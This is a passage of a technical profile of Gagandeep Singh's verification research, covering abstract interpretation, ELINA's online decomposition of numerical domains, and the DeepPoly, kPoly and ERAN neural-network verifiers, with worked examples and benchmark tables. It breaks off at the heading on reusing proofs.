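# Gagandeep Singh: from program analysis at ETH Zurich to certifying AI systems at Illinois

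## Education, appointments and recognition

Gagandeep Singh is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. As a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, he started with ordinary numerical programs, then moved in around 2018 to neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. His doctoral work produced ELINA, a library for analysing programs, and ERAN, a verifier for neural networks. At Illinois he leads the FOCAL Lab (Formally Certified Automation and Learning), where he and his students now also work on large language models.

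### Abstract interpretation

Developers usually check a program or a neural network by running it on a finite set of test inputs, which can find faults but leaves the behaviour on all other inputs unknown. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025), a book-length survey of the field, describes the alternative. A developer first writes a specification that precisely defines a set of inputs, φ, and the set of acceptable outputs for them, ψ. The verifier then has to show that f(φ) ⊆ ψ, meaning that every output the program or network f can produce from those inputs is acceptable. The set φ may be infinite, containing, for example, every version of a photograph rotated by up to some number of degrees.

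A computer cannot run a program on infinitely many inputs one at a time. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, analyses all possible runs at once by computing with sets that contain every value that can occur. An abstract domain is the kind of set an analysis uses, together with the rules for computing on it. In the simplest domain, intervals, the analysis stores a smallest and a largest possible value for each variable.

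If x lies in [0, 10] and a program then sets y = x, an interval analysis stores x ∈ [0, 10] and y ∈ [0, 10] separately. To bound y − x, it subtracts the largest x from the smallest y for the lower bound, and the smallest x from the largest y for the upper bound. This gives [−10, 10], although y − x is always 0. A domain that records relations between variables would also store y = x, which lets the analysis get exactly 0.

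The difference matters when the program uses the result, for example by dividing by y − x + 1. That number is always 1, so the division is safe. The relational analysis can rule out a division by zero, but the interval analysis cannot, because it only places the number in [−9, 11], which includes 0.

Both analyses are sound, meaning that they never report a false property as proved, because both computed sets include the real value. An analysis that put y − x in [1, 10] would be unsound, because it would certify a division by y − x as safe in a program that crashes every time. The two sound analyses differ in precision, which is how closely the computed set fits the values that really occur. Low precision leaves true properties unproved.

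When a sound verifier succeeds, the specification holds, but a failure may mean either that the system is faulty or that the analysis was too coarse. Some failures of the second kind are unavoidable because no algorithm can decide every property of every program. More precise analysis also takes more computing time, and Singh and colleagues treat managing that trade-off as the main consideration in designing a verifier. Most of Singh's doctoral work addressed it.

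### Patna and Zurich

Singh studied computer science and engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Patna from August 2008 to May 2012 and received the President of India Gold Medal. That year he won an ETH Excellence Scholarship and moved to Zurich. He finished his master's degree in September 2014, winning the ETH medal for the best master's thesis, and stayed for a doctorate from November 2014 to September 2020, according to his Grainger College of Engineering faculty profile.

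Singh's two advisers were Martin Vechev, who contributed expertise in programming languages and formal methods, and Markus Püschel, who advised him on the design of fast algorithms, according to Seidlitz (2021), in *Breakthroughs in Automated Formal Reasoning Lead to Gagandeep Singh's Prestigious Dissertation Award*, a profile for the Illinois computer science department. Their combined expertise suited the subject, because an abstract domain has to be sound, which is a question for programming-language theory, and fast enough to be practical, which depends largely on the algorithms. Singh told Seidlitz that for the first few years both men encouraged him to work on the technology and not to worry about papers. During that period, before his work on neural networks, he developed a method for speeding up Polyhedra, a very precise relational domain that had been considered impractical for 40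 years.

By February 2020, while still a doctoral candidate, he was on the job market with a talk entitled "Certified Artificial Intelligence". The biography in Georgia Tech's *SCS Recruiting Seminar* (2020) lists ELINA and ERAN as already in use in universities and industry.

His thesis, *Scalable Automated Reasoning for Programs and Deep Learning*, won the John C. Reynolds Doctoral Dissertation Award in 2021. SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gives the $1,000 award each year. The selection committee, whose reasons appear in full on SIGPLAN's award page, credited Singh with a method for analyzing ordinary programs that splits a program's variables into groups during the analysis to remove redundant computation. He also gave a general construction for extending the method from the Polyhedra domain to others. In addition, he used reinforcement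 learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to choose the steps at which an analysis can give up precision. This need not harm the final result, because later steps may discard some of the precise intermediate results anyway.

The committee started from the premise that standard numerical domains fit neural networks badly because networks contain many non-linear operations. Singh designed domains specifically for neural networks, and the committee singled out one of them, DeepPoly. In 2021, the committee called both ELINA and ERAN the state of the art. It also gave weight to the finished software and to the number of other researchers who had adopted the ideas.

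Singh shared the award with Ralf Jung of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (Saarland Informatics Campus, *MPI-SWS students receive ACM SIGPLAN Dissertation Award two years in a row*). Jung's thesis concerned the programming language Rust, whose type system is meant to prevent memory errors. He built a mathematical model of that type system and wrote the proofs in Coq, a program that checks each step. Both theses are in formal verification, but Jung constructed deep proofs about one language, while Singh built tools that automatically search for simpler proofs about whatever program or network a user supplies.

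### VMware Research and the scheduler paper

In the year or so between finishing his doctorate and starting at Illinois, Singh was affiliated with VMware Research, the research arm of the software company VMware. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021), a paper he co-wrote on neural-network verification, lists him under "VMware Research and UIUC" with a VMware e-mail address. In his profile for PLDI 2021, a programming-languages conference, Singh gave the same two affiliations and wrote that he would start at Illinois as a tenure-track assistant professor in autumn 2021.

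Singh kept his affiliation with VMware after moving to Illinois. VMware Research lists him as an Affiliated Researcher and mentions his professorship. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper by Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, still lists VMware with the university in its byline. None of the biographies published by VMware, the university or Singh gives a start or end date for the affiliation, and it is unclear whether he held a different title before he reached Illinois. The bylines show that the affiliation began by 2021 and lasted until at least 2023.

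Nina Narodytska of VMware co-authored one paper from those years, *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied Decima, a system that uses a graph neural network (a network that takes a web of connected items as its input) to decide which work a cluster of computers should do next. Each job consists of stages, some of which need the output of others. Decima scores every stage that could run next, and the cluster runs the one with the highest score. Learned schedulers of this type outperform hand-written rules, but users also expect other properties, such as strategy-proofness, which means that nobody can get ahead by misdescribing a job. No tool existed to check whether a learned scheduler was strategy-proof.

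An analysis tends to lose precision as it passes through a network, because the excess in its computed sets grows from layer to layer. Existing verifiers typically handled fewer than 20 layers, whereas a scheduler like Decima unrolls into more than 100. Wu and colleagues built a tool, vegas, that works in both directions. A forward pass carries the set of possible inputs through the network. A backward pass starts from the forbidden output and computes what values the earlier neurons would need to produce it. In the paper's small worked example, the forward pass puts one neuron between −0.1 and 1, while the forbidden output would require that neuron to be −1.5 or lower. No value meets both conditions, so the forbidden output is impossible, and the tool can prove this without the slow case-by-case search a verifier would otherwise need.

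Vegas also handles requirements that compare one stage with many rivals. Suppose the network's internal values for three rival stages lie in [−2, 2], [−1, 3] and [3, 5]. Vegas first merges these into one interval, [−2, 5], and tries to prove the requirement for all three rivals together. If that fails, it removes the rival that widens the interval most, here the one with [3, 5], and tries again, checking that rival separately from the other two, whose merged interval is [−2, 3]. The tool also follows sequences of decisions, because a malicious user could submit a job that affects the schedule only several steps later.

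In tests on Decima, vegas was considerably more precise and faster than approaches built from existing verifiers. The properties studied were mostly local, meaning that they cover a neighbourhood of inputs around a given set of jobs. A proof of a local property covers infinitely many inputs, which no test can do, but it does not show that Decima is strategy-proof for every possible workload.

### Illinois and the FOCAL Lab

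Singh taught his first Illinois course, on logic and artificial intelligence, in autumn 2021. Since then he has regularly taught trustworthy AI systems in the autumn and formal software development methods in the spring. His profile at the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science, which includes news up to July 2026, lists him as an assistant professor. He co-chaired the programme committee of the Static Analysis Symposium, a conference on automatic program analysis, in 2022 and is now on its steering committee. He also co-leads a university working group on science and technology policy.

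His most regular faculty collaborator is Sasa Misailovic, an associate professor in the same department, who co-wrote the 2025 survey and the incremental-verification paper with him. Shubham Ugare, the first author of that paper, finished his doctorate in 2025 and joined Meta as a research scientist. Debangshu Banerjee has often co-written papers with Singh on neural-network verification. Jacob Laurel, who worked with Singh and Misailovic on analysing programs that compute derivatives, is now at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Among the younger students, Shaurya Gomber won a departmental prize for his master's thesis in January 2025. Tarun Suresh, an undergraduate co-advised by Singh and Misailovic, won a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship in April 2026 and chose Stanford for his doctorate.

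Singh and another colleague, Charith Mendis, advise the doctoral student Avaljot Singh. The student's home page, *Avaljot Singh*, describes their joint project to check neural-network verifiers. A mistake in one of a verifier's rules can make it unsound without anyone noticing. Researchers can write these rules in ConstraintFlow, a small programming language, and an accompanying tool automatically checks that they are sound.

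A newer line of work concerns mathematical proofs. In July 2026 Calvin Xu, one of Singh's doctoral students, won a contest in theoretical computer science at AI4Math, a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Entrants had to prove statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The problems covered graph theory and combinatorics, computational complexity and the correctness of algorithms. According to the Siebel School, the contest drew 46 competitors and 182 submissions.

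### Grants and awards since 2021

Singh received more awards in 2023 than in any other year. In February he received a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, for "Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification". The project aims to let a verifier reuse parts of earlier proofs when a developer changes the network or the specification, as Seidlitz (2023) explains in *Singh Ready to Prove Deep Neural Networks Can Be Safe and Reliable*. The benefit depends heavily on the case. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), which Singh co-wrote, reports that stored results cover new queries at widely varying rates. Singh told Seidlitz that friends outside computer science were more familiar with the CAREER award than with the dissertation prize, and were now more convinced that he was "doing something good".

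A National Science Foundation grant from August 2022 supports Singh's work on machine learning for cellular networks. He received a Google Research Scholar Award in April 2023, and that November the Amazon-Illinois centre for conversational AI gave him a grant to work on verifying the fairness of language models. On his home page, *Gagandeep Singh*, he also lists "Multiple Amazon Research Awards" without years or project titles, so it is unclear how many there were or whether they include the centre's grant. Students in his group have won fellowships from Qualcomm and Bloomberg.

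Singh's biography on Researchr, a website that hosts computer science conference programmes, also lists a research grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has been a major funder of AI safety research. He gives no year, amount or project, and his own biographies are the only evidence of the grant.

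## ELINA: making precise program analysis fast

ELINA, the ETH Library for Numerical Analysis, is a collection of abstract domains that program-analysis tools can call. Singh worked first on the Octagon domain and then on the more precise Polyhedra domain, which Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs had introduced in 1978. Polyhedra can represent any linear inequality between a program's variables, so it can prove properties that faster domains miss, but the computation it requires can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had mostly responded by devising less precise domains. Singh instead looked for a faster way to compute the same result.

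### From intervals to polyhedra

The standard numerical domains differ in which inequalities they allow. In the table below, x, y and z are program variables and c is a constant. Each domain also allows the inequalities in the rows above it.

| Domain | Inequalities allowed | Example | Usual cost for n variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | bounds on a single variable | x ≤ 10 | grows in proportion to n |
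| Zones | differences: x − y ≤ c | index − length ≤ −1 | up to n³ |
| Octagons | sums and differences: ±x ± y ≤ c | x + y ≤ 5 | up to n³ |
| Polyhedra | a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c, for any integers a₁ to aₙ | 2x + 3y − z ≤ 7 | exponential in the worst case |

Zones can express that an array index stays below the array's length. Octagons lose information when a constraint has a coefficient other than 1 or −1. Suppose an analysis has established that x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 0, and the program then tests whether x − 2y ≤ 0. Polyhedra can store that condition exactly. An Octagon analysis can store only the consequences x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 and x − y ≤ 0, which also admit points that fail the test, such as x = −1, y = −1.

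Restricting the inequalities is not enough to make an analysis fast. *A Practical Construction for Decomposing Numerical Abstract Domains* (Singh, Püschel and Vechev, 2018) points out that the most precise possible assignment in the Octagon domain has the same exponential worst case as in Polyhedra. Octagon libraries usually avoid this exponential worst case by computing a less precise result.

### Where the cost comes from

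A Polyhedra library normally stores each set twice, once as a list of inequalities and once as a list of corner points (plus directions, if the set extends to infinity). Inequalities make it fast to add a condition, and corner points make it fast to join two sets, which an analysis has to do wherever two branches of a program meet again. The library therefore keeps converting between the two forms, and the conversion takes exponential time.

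If 20 variables each lie in [0, 1], 40 inequalities, two per variable, describe the set of possible values. The corners of this set are the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of zeros and ones. If the library instead keeps four separate blocks of five variables, each block has 2⁵ = 32 corners, for a total of 128. The blocks hold the same information, because combining one corner from each block in every possible way gives all 32⁴ = 1,048,576 corners of the full set.

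This only works if no inequality links variables in different blocks. In real programs, most variables are unrelated at any moment, and a single statement involves only a few of them. When Singh and his advisers analysed one Linux network driver, the analysis tracked 88 variables on average, but the largest group of related variables averaged only four.

### Online decomposition, step by step

To find the blocks, one can start with each variable in its own block and merge the blocks of any two variables that appear in the same inequality. Repeating this from scratch at every statement would be too slow, since for Octagons it would take about as long as many of the operations it was supposed to speed up. Singh's method instead updates the blocks as the analysis runs, which is why he calls it online decomposition. The updated blocks must never separate variables that an inequality links, but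 they may be larger than necessary, which slows the analysis without making it less precise.

Suppose the blocks are {a, b, c}, {d, e} and {f}, and the program tests whether c + f ≤ 0. The condition links c and f, so the analysis merges their blocks into {a, b, c, f}. It applies the test to that block and leaves {d, e} unchanged.

For an assignment, the analysis merges the blocks of all the variables in the statement, but it can sometimes split the result again. Suppose it has inferred that a ≤ b, b ≤ c and d ≤ e, and the program then sets b = d. Merging would put all five variables in one block. However, the assignment overwrites the old value of b, leaving only its consequence a ≤ c, and relates the new b to d and e. The analysis can therefore use the blocks {a, c} and {b, d, e}.

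Suppose the analysis joins two branches of a program, one ending with x ≤ 2, y ≤ 1 and z ≤ 3, and the other with x ≤ 1, y ≤ 3 and z ≤ 3. It first finds blocks that are valid for both branches, here one per variable. It copies any block on which the branches agree, so z ≤ 3 goes into the result. It has to merge the blocks that differ, because the choice of branch relates x to y. x + y is at most 3 in the first branch and 4 in the second, so x + y ≤ 4 holds after the join. Treating x and y separately would give only x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 3, which allow a sum of 5.

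An ordinary Octagon join on all three variables would also store x + z ≤ 5 and y + z ≤ 6, which already follow from the separate bounds on x, y and z. Decomposition also keeps its precision in general because the blocks already imply the inequalities it leaves out between them.

An older technique, variable packing, also divides variables into groups, but it fixes the groups before the analysis starts, for example by grouping variables that occur in the same statement. If two variables in different groups become related during the analysis, variable packing loses the relation, whereas online decomposition merges their blocks to keep it.

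### One construction for many domains

Singh and his advisers first worked out the decomposition by hand, for Octagons in 2015 and for Polyhedra in 2017. Decomposing another domain, or another implementation of the same one, meant redesigning its operations, typically around 40 of them. The 2018 construction removes most of that work. It treats an existing operation as a black box, uses the program statement and the current blocks to determine which variables the operation can affect, and runs it unchanged on only those variables. It applies to any domain built from linear inequalities, and the three researchers implemented it for Polyhedra, Octagons and Zones.

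The decomposed operation matches the original exactly if, apart from redundant inequalities, the original adds or changes inequalities only within the affected block and keeps the rest. A sound operation can violate this condition. For example, given a + b ≤ 0, c + d ≤ 5 and the test e + f ≤ 0, it could return only a + b + c + d + e + f ≤ 5. This inequality is true, but it discards the original facts and links all six variables. Most operations used in practice meet the condition.

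Singh and colleagues could not guarantee identical results when analyzing loops with Octagons and Zones, although they got them on most of their benchmarks. To make sure that the analysis of a loop finishes, a domain uses widening, which discards bounds that keep growing. The standard widening for Octagons and Zones depends on how a set is written down, so two descriptions of the same set can lead to different final results. The standard Polyhedra widening does not have this problem.

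### What the experiments found

In *Making Numerical Program Analysis Fast* (2015), Singh, Püschel and Vechev compared their Octagon code with APRON, a widely used library, on 17 benchmarks from four existing analysis tools. Their code kept APRON's interface, so the tools could use it directly. The Octagon part of the analysis ran between 2.7 and 146 times faster than with APRON, and more than 10 times faster on nine of the benchmarks.

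Part of that gain came from ordinary performance engineering. When most variables are related, the library stops decomposing and uses a full table of bounds. For that case, the researchers roughly halved the arithmetic in the most time-consuming operation and used processor instructions that handle several numbers at once. On one benchmark, the table was full until widening removed many of the bounds midway through the analysis. The library then began decomposing, which made that operation more than 1,000 times faster than an optimised version without decomposition.

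The speedup for a whole analysis was smaller, because the tools also do work besides Octagon operations. In the best case, the total time fell from 266 seconds to 14.2, an 18.7-fold speedup. The benchmark with the 146-fold Octagon speedup finished only 4.2 times faster overall. On four others, Octagon operations had taken less than 1% of the time, so the total barely changed.

*Fast polyhedra abstract domain* (Singh, Püschel and Vechev, 2017) reported much larger speedups for Polyhedra, of two to five orders of magnitude for complete analyses on all the larger benchmarks. In many cases the new analysis finished in seconds where earlier code ran out of memory or hit a four-hour limit.

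The 2018 experiments compared the general construction with the hand-decomposed ELINA and the Parma Polyhedra Library (PPL), which does not decompose. The programs came from a software-verification competition, and the table shows five of the 13 for which the researchers gave full Polyhedra results. The last column compares the average size of the largest block under the general construction with the average number of variables.

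| Program | PPL | ELINA, by hand | ELINA, general construction | Largest block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| net_fddi_skfp | 6,142 s, 7.2 GB | 9.2 s, 0.9 GB | 4.4 s, 0.3 GB | 9 of 88 |
| usb_core_main0 | 4,003 s, 1.4 GB | 65 s, 2 GB | 29 s, 0.7 GB | 11 of 72 |
| staging_vt6656 | over 4 hours | 2 s, 0.4 GB | 0.5 s, 0.1 GB | 4 of 53 |
| p19_l59 | out of memory | 70 s, 1.7 GB | 12 s, 0.6 GB | 8 of 358 |
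| net_ppp | 10,530 s, 0.1 GB | 924 s, 0.3 GB | 891 s, 0.1 GB | 28 of 58 |

PPL ran out of memory on six of the 13 programs and out of time on two. Both versions of ELINA finished all 13. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, taking only programs on which PPL ran for at least two minutes. On programs outside this group, the general construction was about 1.4 times faster than the hand-made version on average.

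Decomposition helps least when the variables really are related. In net_ppp, a Linux networking driver, the largest block averaged 20 variables even when the blocks were as small as they could validly be. The analysis still took almost 15 minutes, and the general construction gained almost nothing over the hand-made one. If every variable depends on every other, there is only one block and the exponential worst case remains.

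Decomposition gave smaller speedups for the simpler domains. The general construction was up to 40 times faster than versions without decomposition for Octagons and about six times faster for Zones. Octagon analysis usually takes less computation than Polyhedra analysis, but on one driver it took 532 seconds and Polyhedra took 1.9, because the Octagon widening needed longer to converge.

Decomposition also improved precision in some cases because it led to fewer integer overflows. All the Polyhedra libraries in the comparison stored numbers as 64-bit integers. When a number grew too large, they discarded all information about the variables at that point, which is sound but very imprecise. This happened 58 times with PPL on the 13 programs and 21 times with the general construction.

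### Learning what to leave out

Large blocks need a different method, and Singh used machine learning. If a single inequality links two blocks of five variables, the analysis has to handle them as one block of ten. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, compared with 32 for a five-dimensional cube. Dropping the inequality separates the blocks again but may lose a fact that a later proof needs.

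In 2018 Singh, Püschel and Vechev used reinforcement learning to make this choice. At each join, the analysis can use any of several sound versions of the operation, some of which drop inequalities to break up large blocks. Training rewards the system for running fast and keeping useful bounds. The system learns to choose a version based on features of the current state, such as block sizes.

Lait, a later method, trains a neural network to recognise inequalities that the analysis can remove with little effect on its final result. Jingxuan He, Singh, Püschel and Vechev presented it at PLDI 2020 in "Learning Fast and Precise Numerical Analysis". According to ETH Zurich's *ELINA* page, the library now includes Lait and domains designed for neural networks.

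Neither method can make the analysis unsound, however badly the learned part performs. Removing an inequality only enlarges the set, so it still contains every value that can occur. But neither method guarantees equal precision. In the abstract of his thesis, *Scalable Automated Reasoning for Programs and Deep Learning* (2020), Singh says that decomposition works "without any precision loss" and learning "without significant precision loss".

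### Generating the analysis itself

In ELINA, people still write the basic operations of each domain by hand. Singh's group at Illinois has since worked on generating them automatically. In October 2026 he presented "Synthesizing Adaptive and Scalable Abstract Interpreters" at the Static Analysis Symposium. Researchr lists him as its presenter, not its author, so it was probably an invited lecture rather than a refereed paper. Its title closely matches two papers his group had published that June, so it probably drew on them.

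The first paper grew out of a 2025 preprint. Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2025) explain in *Universal Synthesis of Differentiably Tunable Numerical Abstract Transformers* that hand-written operations usually handle one kind of instruction in one domain, which prevents precise reasoning about several instructions together. For example, if a program sets t = 2x and then y = t − x, y ends up equal to x. An Octagon analysis can store y = x but not t = 2x, so it loses the relation if it handles the steps one at a time.

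The group's method defines a family of sound results for an instruction or a sequence of instructions, and uses adjustable numbers to select one. It searches the family by gradient descent, changing the numbers a little at a time in the direction that makes the result more precise. Because every result in the family is sound, the user can stop after a few steps. The learned methods also trade precision for speed, but here the user can set the trade-off directly through the number of steps. In *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026) reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

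The second paper, *SAIL* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2026), uses language models to write the operations for neural-network verification, which must handle complicated non-linear functions. A model proposes a candidate, the system checks its form and soundness, and a cost function guides further attempts. The generated operations matched the precision of hand-designed ones, and for some functions they were the first sound and precise operations in the literature.

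## DeepPoly and ERAN: proving properties of neural networks

ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks, takes a trained network and a specification and tries to prove that the network meets it. The specification is usually robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. For images, each pixel may typically change by up to a fixed amount ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so allowing only two values per pixel already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images, far too many to test. DeepPoly, ERAN's central abstract domain, covers every allowed image in one analysis.

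### Why networks needed a new domain

A network computes its answer in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds the products and a constant, and then usually applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The domains in ELINA are poorly suited to this. Octagons cannot represent a relation with a weight such as 0.031. Polyhedra can represent one, but decomposition does little to reduce the computation they require, because each neuron in a fully connected layer depends on every neuron in the previous layer.

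AI², the first verifier to apply abstract interpretation to neural networks, used zonotopes, which express each variable as a weighted sum of shared unknowns. Zonotopes handle weighted sums exactly, but AI² had only general-purpose rules for ReLU and lost much of its precision there. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a system with better zonotope rules for ReLU. DeepPoly followed a few months later and did not use zonotopes.

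### How DeepPoly computes its bounds

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepPoly, which stores an interval, one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron. The linear bounds may refer only to earlier neurons. With two per neuron, a network with n variables has at most 2n linear bounds, whereas Polyhedra can need exponentially many.

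Weighted sums cause no loss, because both linear bounds can equal the sum itself. Suppose the input h to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is h, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. DeepPoly approximates only when l is negative and u is positive:

λh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), with λ = 0 or λ = 1.

The upper bound is the straight line between ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. For the lower bound, DeepPoly chooses λ = 0 if u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. Keeping both lower bounds would be more precise, but a neuron that adds p such outputs could then have 2ᵖ lower bounds.

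For example, let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both sums lie in [−2, 2], so interval analysis places each ReLU's output in [0, 2] and gives the bound y ≤ 4. But y could only reach 4 if both sums were 2 at once, which would require x₁ = 2.

DeepPoly uses l = −2 and u = 2 in its upper bound, which gives ReLU(h) ≤ h/2 + 1. It then substitutes the expressions for the two sums:

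y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which interval analysis cannot detect. In a deeper network, DeepPoly repeats this back-substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and with its lower bound if it is negative.

The true maximum of y is 2, which it reaches whenever x₁ = 1. DeepPoly could therefore prove that y ≤ 3 but not that y ≤ 2.5, although both are true.

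To prove robustness, DeepPoly applies back-substitution to the difference between the correct label's score and each other label's score. In Singh and colleagues' example, one score lies in [1, 5.5] and the other in [0, 2]. These intervals overlap, so they aren't enough to prove which score is higher. Back-substitution on the difference shows that the first score is always at least 1 higher.

### What DeepPoly could certify in 2019

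The 2019 experiments used the first 100 test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and left out those the network misclassified. The table gives the share of the remaining images for which each system proved robustness.

| Network and hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | DeepPoly up to 4 times faster |
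| MNIST, fully connected, 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | DeepPoly up to 2.5 times faster |
| MNIST, fully connected with tanh, 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% | DeepZ up to 35 s, DeepPoly up to 15 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | DeepZ 17 s, DeepPoly 88 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | DeepZ 133 s, DeepPoly 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | DeepZ 46 s, DeepPoly 331 s |

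DeepPoly gained most on fully connected networks, especially the one that uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. In convolutional networks, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. Zonotopes make better use of this, so DeepZ was faster on those networks and in a few cases proved slightly more. The three convolutional networks in the table had also been trained with DiffAI, which makes networks easier to certify. Without such training, the certified share dropped at much smaller values of ε.

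DeepPoly also produced the first proof of robustness to rotation with interpolated pixels. It showed that a small network recognises one image of a 3 at every angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even if each pixel also changes by up to 0.001. A single set containing all the rotated images was too coarse, so the researchers split the range into 220 half-degree steps and divided each step into 300 smaller pieces to bound the pixel values. The proof took about eight minutes.

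Researchers later extended DeepPoly to other types of networks and to larger ones. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) applies it to networks that process speech. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a later method that ran up to 170 times faster than DeepPoly and handled networks of up to 967,000 neurons.

### Treating several neurons together

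DeepPoly's bound of 3 in the example is too high because it approximates each ReLU separately. Write h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each can be as large as 2 or as small as −2, but |h₁| + |h₂| never exceeds 2. Since ReLU(h) = (h + |h|)/2,

ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) ≤ (h₁ + h₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

This joint bound gives the exact maximum. No analysis that bounds each ReLU using only its own input can find it, even if it keeps both lower bounds.

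kPoly, a verifier within ERAN, finds such joint bounds automatically. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Treating all n ReLUs in a layer jointly would mean combining 2ⁿ cases, so kPoly works on small groups of k neurons, usually two or three. It first uses DeepPoly to bound sums and differences of the inputs in each group, such as h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. From these it computes the tightest set of linear inequalities that holds for the group's inputs and outputs together. A linear-programming solver then uses the inequalities to try to prove the property.

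The researchers tested kPoly on the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 in each test set and chose difficult values of ε.

| Network and neurons | ε | Images | DeepPoly | kPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,810 | 0.015 | 950 | 27%, 0.9 s | 53%, 464 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 | 0.12 | 980 | 16%, 3 s | 35%, 477 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 | 0.3 | 929 | 77%, 21 s | 79%, 40 s |
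| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,464 | 2/255 | 631 | 67%, 43 s | 73%, 346 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 107,496 | 8/255 | 290 | 84%, 12 s | 84%, 91 s |

On the first two networks, which had no special training, kPoly roughly doubled the number of proofs but took minutes per image instead of seconds. It added much less on the other three, whose training had already made them more robust. The high share on the largest network is less impressive than it looks because that network classified only 290 of the 1,000 images correctly.

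PRIMA, a 2022 POPL conference paper that Singh co-wrote, replaces kPoly's exact computation for each group with a faster approximation. It also extends the method from ReLU to other non-linear functions.

### Splitting cases: the verifiers that lead now

Splitting the problem into cases can also recover lost precision. In the example, each ReLU input is either positive or negative, which gives four cases. In these cases, y equals 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁, and never exceeds 2. This method is called branch and bound. A verifier computes bounds as DeepPoly does, splits on a neuron if the bounds are too loose, and repeats the process on each half. Given enough time, the method can settle any such question about a ReLU network, but n neurons whose inputs could have either sign can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

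*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the annual competition's results for 13 tools, none of them ERAN. The main track had 24 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one, and the organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each set received 100.

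| Tool | Score | Problems solved, of 3,373 | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | linear bounds with branch and bound |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | a mixture, including linear bounds, zonotopes and branch and bound |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | zonotopes with branch and bound |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | logical search combined with abstraction |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | linear bounds without splitting |

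The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by Huan Zhang, also at Illinois. It builds on CROWN, which Zhang and others published in 2018, shortly before DeepPoly appeared. CROWN and DeepPoly both push linear bounds backwards through the network, and according to Singh and colleagues, they have the same precision. α,β-CROWN also adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent. It can adjust the slope λ this way, whereas DeepPoly fixes λ at 0 or 1. Any value in between is also sound, and some give tighter results.

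SuperSimple indicates how much the additions matter. It searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN's linear bounds, with and without the adjustment, but never splits cases. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the gap is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Vibecheck came close to the winner even though two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in only two months, using the AI system Claude Code to write the program. Evidently, people no longer need much expertise in programming these methods to build a competitive verifier.

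The basic bound computation is also still getting faster. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a system called SCEPTER ran 18 times faster on one network than auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN is built on. On another network, GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, was faster than SCEPTER.

Large networks remain difficult to verify. The competition included an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only 18 problems involved it. In a separate test on much smaller networks trained to be certifiable, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions within 1,000 seconds each.

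### Reusing proofs

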